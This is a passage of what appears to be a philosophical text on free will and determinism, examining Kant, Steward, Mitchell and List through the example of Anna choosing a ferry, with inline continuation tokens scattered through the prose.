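In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) rejected the view that people act freely if their own ideas and desires determine their actions, calling it a "wretched subterfuge". He would argue that if Anna's decision follows from earlier states, whether in her mind or outside it, then it follows from the past, which is no longer in her power. She would have only "the freedom of a turnspit", a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up.

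Kant's turnspit joke works well against the view that an inner source is enough for freedom, but less well as an account of reasoning. A turnspit keeps turning when the meat has burned, whereas Anna would change her plans if she heard that the ferry had broken down. Kant's example in this passage is a theft, and he asks how the thief could have refrained from it. Even if determinism means that the thief couldn't have refrained, he may still have had a reason for stealing.

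Kant argued in the third part of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we can't conceive of a reason that knowingly lets something outside it direct its judgments, because the person judging would then attribute the judgment to an impulse and not to reason. Reason, he held, must regard itself as the author of its principles, independent of outside influences. He concluded that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom.

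People can't coolly judge that something is true while thinking that an irrelevant cause determines their judgment, but they can while thinking that the evidence determines it. Suppose Ben is convinced that a bridge is open, and then learns that a hypnotist planted the conviction. He can't go on treating it as his verdict on the evidence and has to look again. If he learns instead that seeing cars cross the bridge made his belief inevitable, he has no reason to give it up. The hypnotist could have produced the belief even if the bridge had been closed, whereas the cars are evidence that it is open.

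In this argument, Kant assumes freedom only as an idea that rational beings act on. He explains in a footnote that this way he doesn't have to prove theoretically that they are free. He thought that people can regard themselves from two standpoints, as part of the world of the senses, where natural laws determine what they do, and as intelligences that belong to a different order. He also held that nobody can explain how freedom is possible.

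He was right to be cautious, because an activity can require thoughts that are false. A goalkeeper may have to believe that he will stop the next penalty in order to play his best, but believing it doesn't make it true. If judging required Anna to think that her judgments had no earlier causes, that thought might also be useful but false. In fact, she has to think that she is going by the evidence, and this can be true even if determinism is true.

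### Steward on settling

Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that determinism rules out all action, whether or not it involves reason. For her, an agent is a creature that can settle certain things, above all how its own body moves. When Anna reaches for her coat, she settles at that moment whether her arm will move. If determinism were true, the distant past would already have settled this, so nothing would be left for her to settle. The same is true of a dog fetching a stick. Since animals plainly act, Steward thinks we have good reason to believe that determinism is false.

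Her answer to the randomness objection is that agents need only the power to refrain. When Anna has every reason to go and none to stay, it is enough that she doesn't have to start moving at that moment. There needn't be a real chance that she will decide to stay. This answer is attractive because it doesn't make an agent's freedom depend on a readiness to act irrationally.

The argument depends on what "settle" means. In one sense, a matter is settled once earlier facts guarantee how it will turn out. In another, whatever finally makes the difference settles it, as the last vote does in an evenly divided committee. If determinism is true, the past guaranteed how the last member would vote, but her vote still decided the motion. Steward would reply that a voter whose choice is determined only passes on a result that was already fixed. This reply is close to Plotinus's demand for a first-hand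 cause, and people who don't share that demand can say that Anna settles the matter by making up her mind.

Even if Steward is right, her argument doesn't distinguish acts of reason from what the dog does, since it puts Anna and the dog in the same group and separates both from the rain. It also fits judgment less well than bodily movement. Anna could have left her coat on its hook a little longer, but it isn't clear that she could have held off concluding that she needed the ferry once she saw that the bridge was closed and the ferry was the only other way across. Even if she couldn't have, the conclusion seems no less hers.

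### Mitchell on noisy brains

In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that the laws of physics don't fully fix what happens next and that nervous systems are noisy, since some of the molecular events in nerve cells are partly random. Animals evolved to cope with this noise and even use it, for example to try out new behavior. Mitchell thinks that because the lowest physical level leaves the outcome open, the organization of the whole animal can help determine it, and that this organization reflects what signals mean to the animal.

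Mitchell's account is more sophisticated than the swerve because it doesn't equate decisions with random events. Noise might make Anna think of a neighbor who owns a rowing boat, and her knowledge of the current would then lead her to reject the idea of using it. Dennett had similarly suggested in 1978 that chance affects which considerations come to mind and the person then weighs them.

Sapolsky doubts that random events among particles have much effect on behavior, and adds that if they did, they would produce random behavior rather than free will. The second point is fair against anyone who lets noise make the final choice, but Mitchell doesn't. A better objection is that, in the example of the boat, noise only brings up the idea that Anna's reasoning then evaluates. She rejects the boat because the current is too strong, and nothing random has to happen for her to see this. A deterministic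 process that brought up ideas in an unpredictable order could also have supplied the thought of the boat.

In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) develop Mitchell's earlier view about meaning. They argue that to fully explain behavior, neuroscientists must explain why a brain is set up so that a given signal has the effect it has, as well as which neurons trigger which others. They say this explanation includes the animal's history and what the signal means to it. Their argument strengthens the case that reasons are causes, but it doesn't require the brain to be indeterministic, since a determined brain would also have a history that explains how it is set up.

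### List's two levels

In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), List argues that agents have alternatives even if physics is deterministic.

Let a₁ and a₂ be two possible physical states of the world at nine o'clock. They differ only in the exact timing of a few impulses in Anna's brain. Both realize the same agential state, A, in which she has the same beliefs and desires and is considering the same two ferries. Suppose too that everything before nine was the same in psychological terms. The physical laws are deterministic:

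a₁ → b₁

a₂ → b₂

In b₁ Anna chooses the ten o'clock ferry, and in b₂ the eleven o'clock one. Anyone who knew the world was in physical state a₁ could infer that she would choose the early ferry. But the psychological state A doesn't include the timing of the impulses, so given A and everything psychological that led up to it, she might choose either ferry. Two futures can therefore be possible at the level of agents even when only one is possible at the physical level.

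List holds that these agent-level possibilities are the ones that matter, because agents, not particles, make choices. In his view, asking what Anna can choose given the exact state of her particles mixes up two levels of description. He also argues that the possibilities are real, since the best explanations of human behavior treat people as choosing among options.

The model's mathematics is sound and shows that determinism at one level doesn't imply determinism at every other. It is much less clear whether this gives Anna the alternatives that Alexander wanted. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu argued in *Supervenient Freedom and the Free Will Deadlock* (2017) that theories of this kind don't break the deadlock between the two sides. An incompatibilist can say that Anna's actual circumstances included a₁, even if a psychologist's description leaves it out, and that from a₁ she could only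 have chosen the early ferry.

The model also applies to the weather. "Moist air and falling pressure at nine o'clock" fits a huge number of molecular arrangements, only some of which lead to rain by noon. Rain therefore has alternatives at the level of weather, just as Anna has them at the level of agents. List can reply that he never thought alternatives were enough for free will, which he says also requires goals and control over one's actions. That is a fair defense of his theory of free will, but it means that Anna is distinguished from the rain by her goals and control, not by having alternatives.

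The randomness objection applies here too. In the model, Anna has the same reasons whether she chooses ten or eleven, and the difference comes from the timing of impulses she knows nothing about. The model also fits poorly with the test that List and Menzies used against the exclusion argument. If A could easily have led to either choice, then by that test being in A didn't cause her to choose the early ferry. List can say that her decision, once made, controls which ferry she boards. But the more open the decision was, given all her reasons, the less those reasons explain it.

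### Proofs and choices

Anna reads Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result must therefore have a prime factor that isn't on the list, so no finite list of primes is complete.

Once Anna understands the steps and has them all in mind, she can't seriously doubt the conclusion, but nobody would say that she has stopped reasoning. If there were a one-in-ten chance that she would take the same steps, understand them equally well, and conclude instead that there is a largest prime, she would be worse at mathematics. The French philosopher René Descartes made a similar point in his *Meditations* (1641). When he saw very clearly that something was true, he couldn't help judging that it was, and he felt all the freer for it. He thought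 a person has the lowest grade of freedom when no reason inclines them one way rather than another, a state he called indifference.

When Anna follows a proof in a book, it must be possible to get the proof wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to get right. She should also be disposed to object if the book contains a faulty step. Both conditions can hold even if the past guaranteed that the book would contain no faulty step and that she would follow the proof correctly.

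A choice differs from a belief in that it helps to determine the matter it is about. Anna's conclusion about whether there is a largest prime doesn't affect whether there is one, but her choice of ferry helps to determine which ferry she takes. She can withhold judgment when the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, but if two ferries seem equally good, she has to pick one eventually, perhaps by tossing a coin, or she will miss both. Critics of medieval philosophers told of a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

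When a traveller's reasons support taking a ferry but don't favour the ten o'clock or the eleven o'clock, either choice is compatible with good reasoning. If she tosses a coin and takes the ten o'clock, she has a reason for taking a ferry and for using a coin to decide, but none for preferring ten to eleven. But if the eleven o'clock ferry would make her late, an open chance of her choosing it would only be a chance of her making a mistake.

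Some choices are harder because the reasons are of different kinds, like Alexander's noble, pleasant and useful aims. A woman might have to choose between a better-paid job abroad and one near her parents, with no common scale for comparing them. Philosophers who believe in open alternatives often think that she is deciding what kind of person to be, and that she couldn't do so if the past had already decided it. They may be right about what it takes to create one's own character. But if she takes the job near her parents because they need her, she has chosen for a reason, even if her past fixed how much their needs would matter to her.
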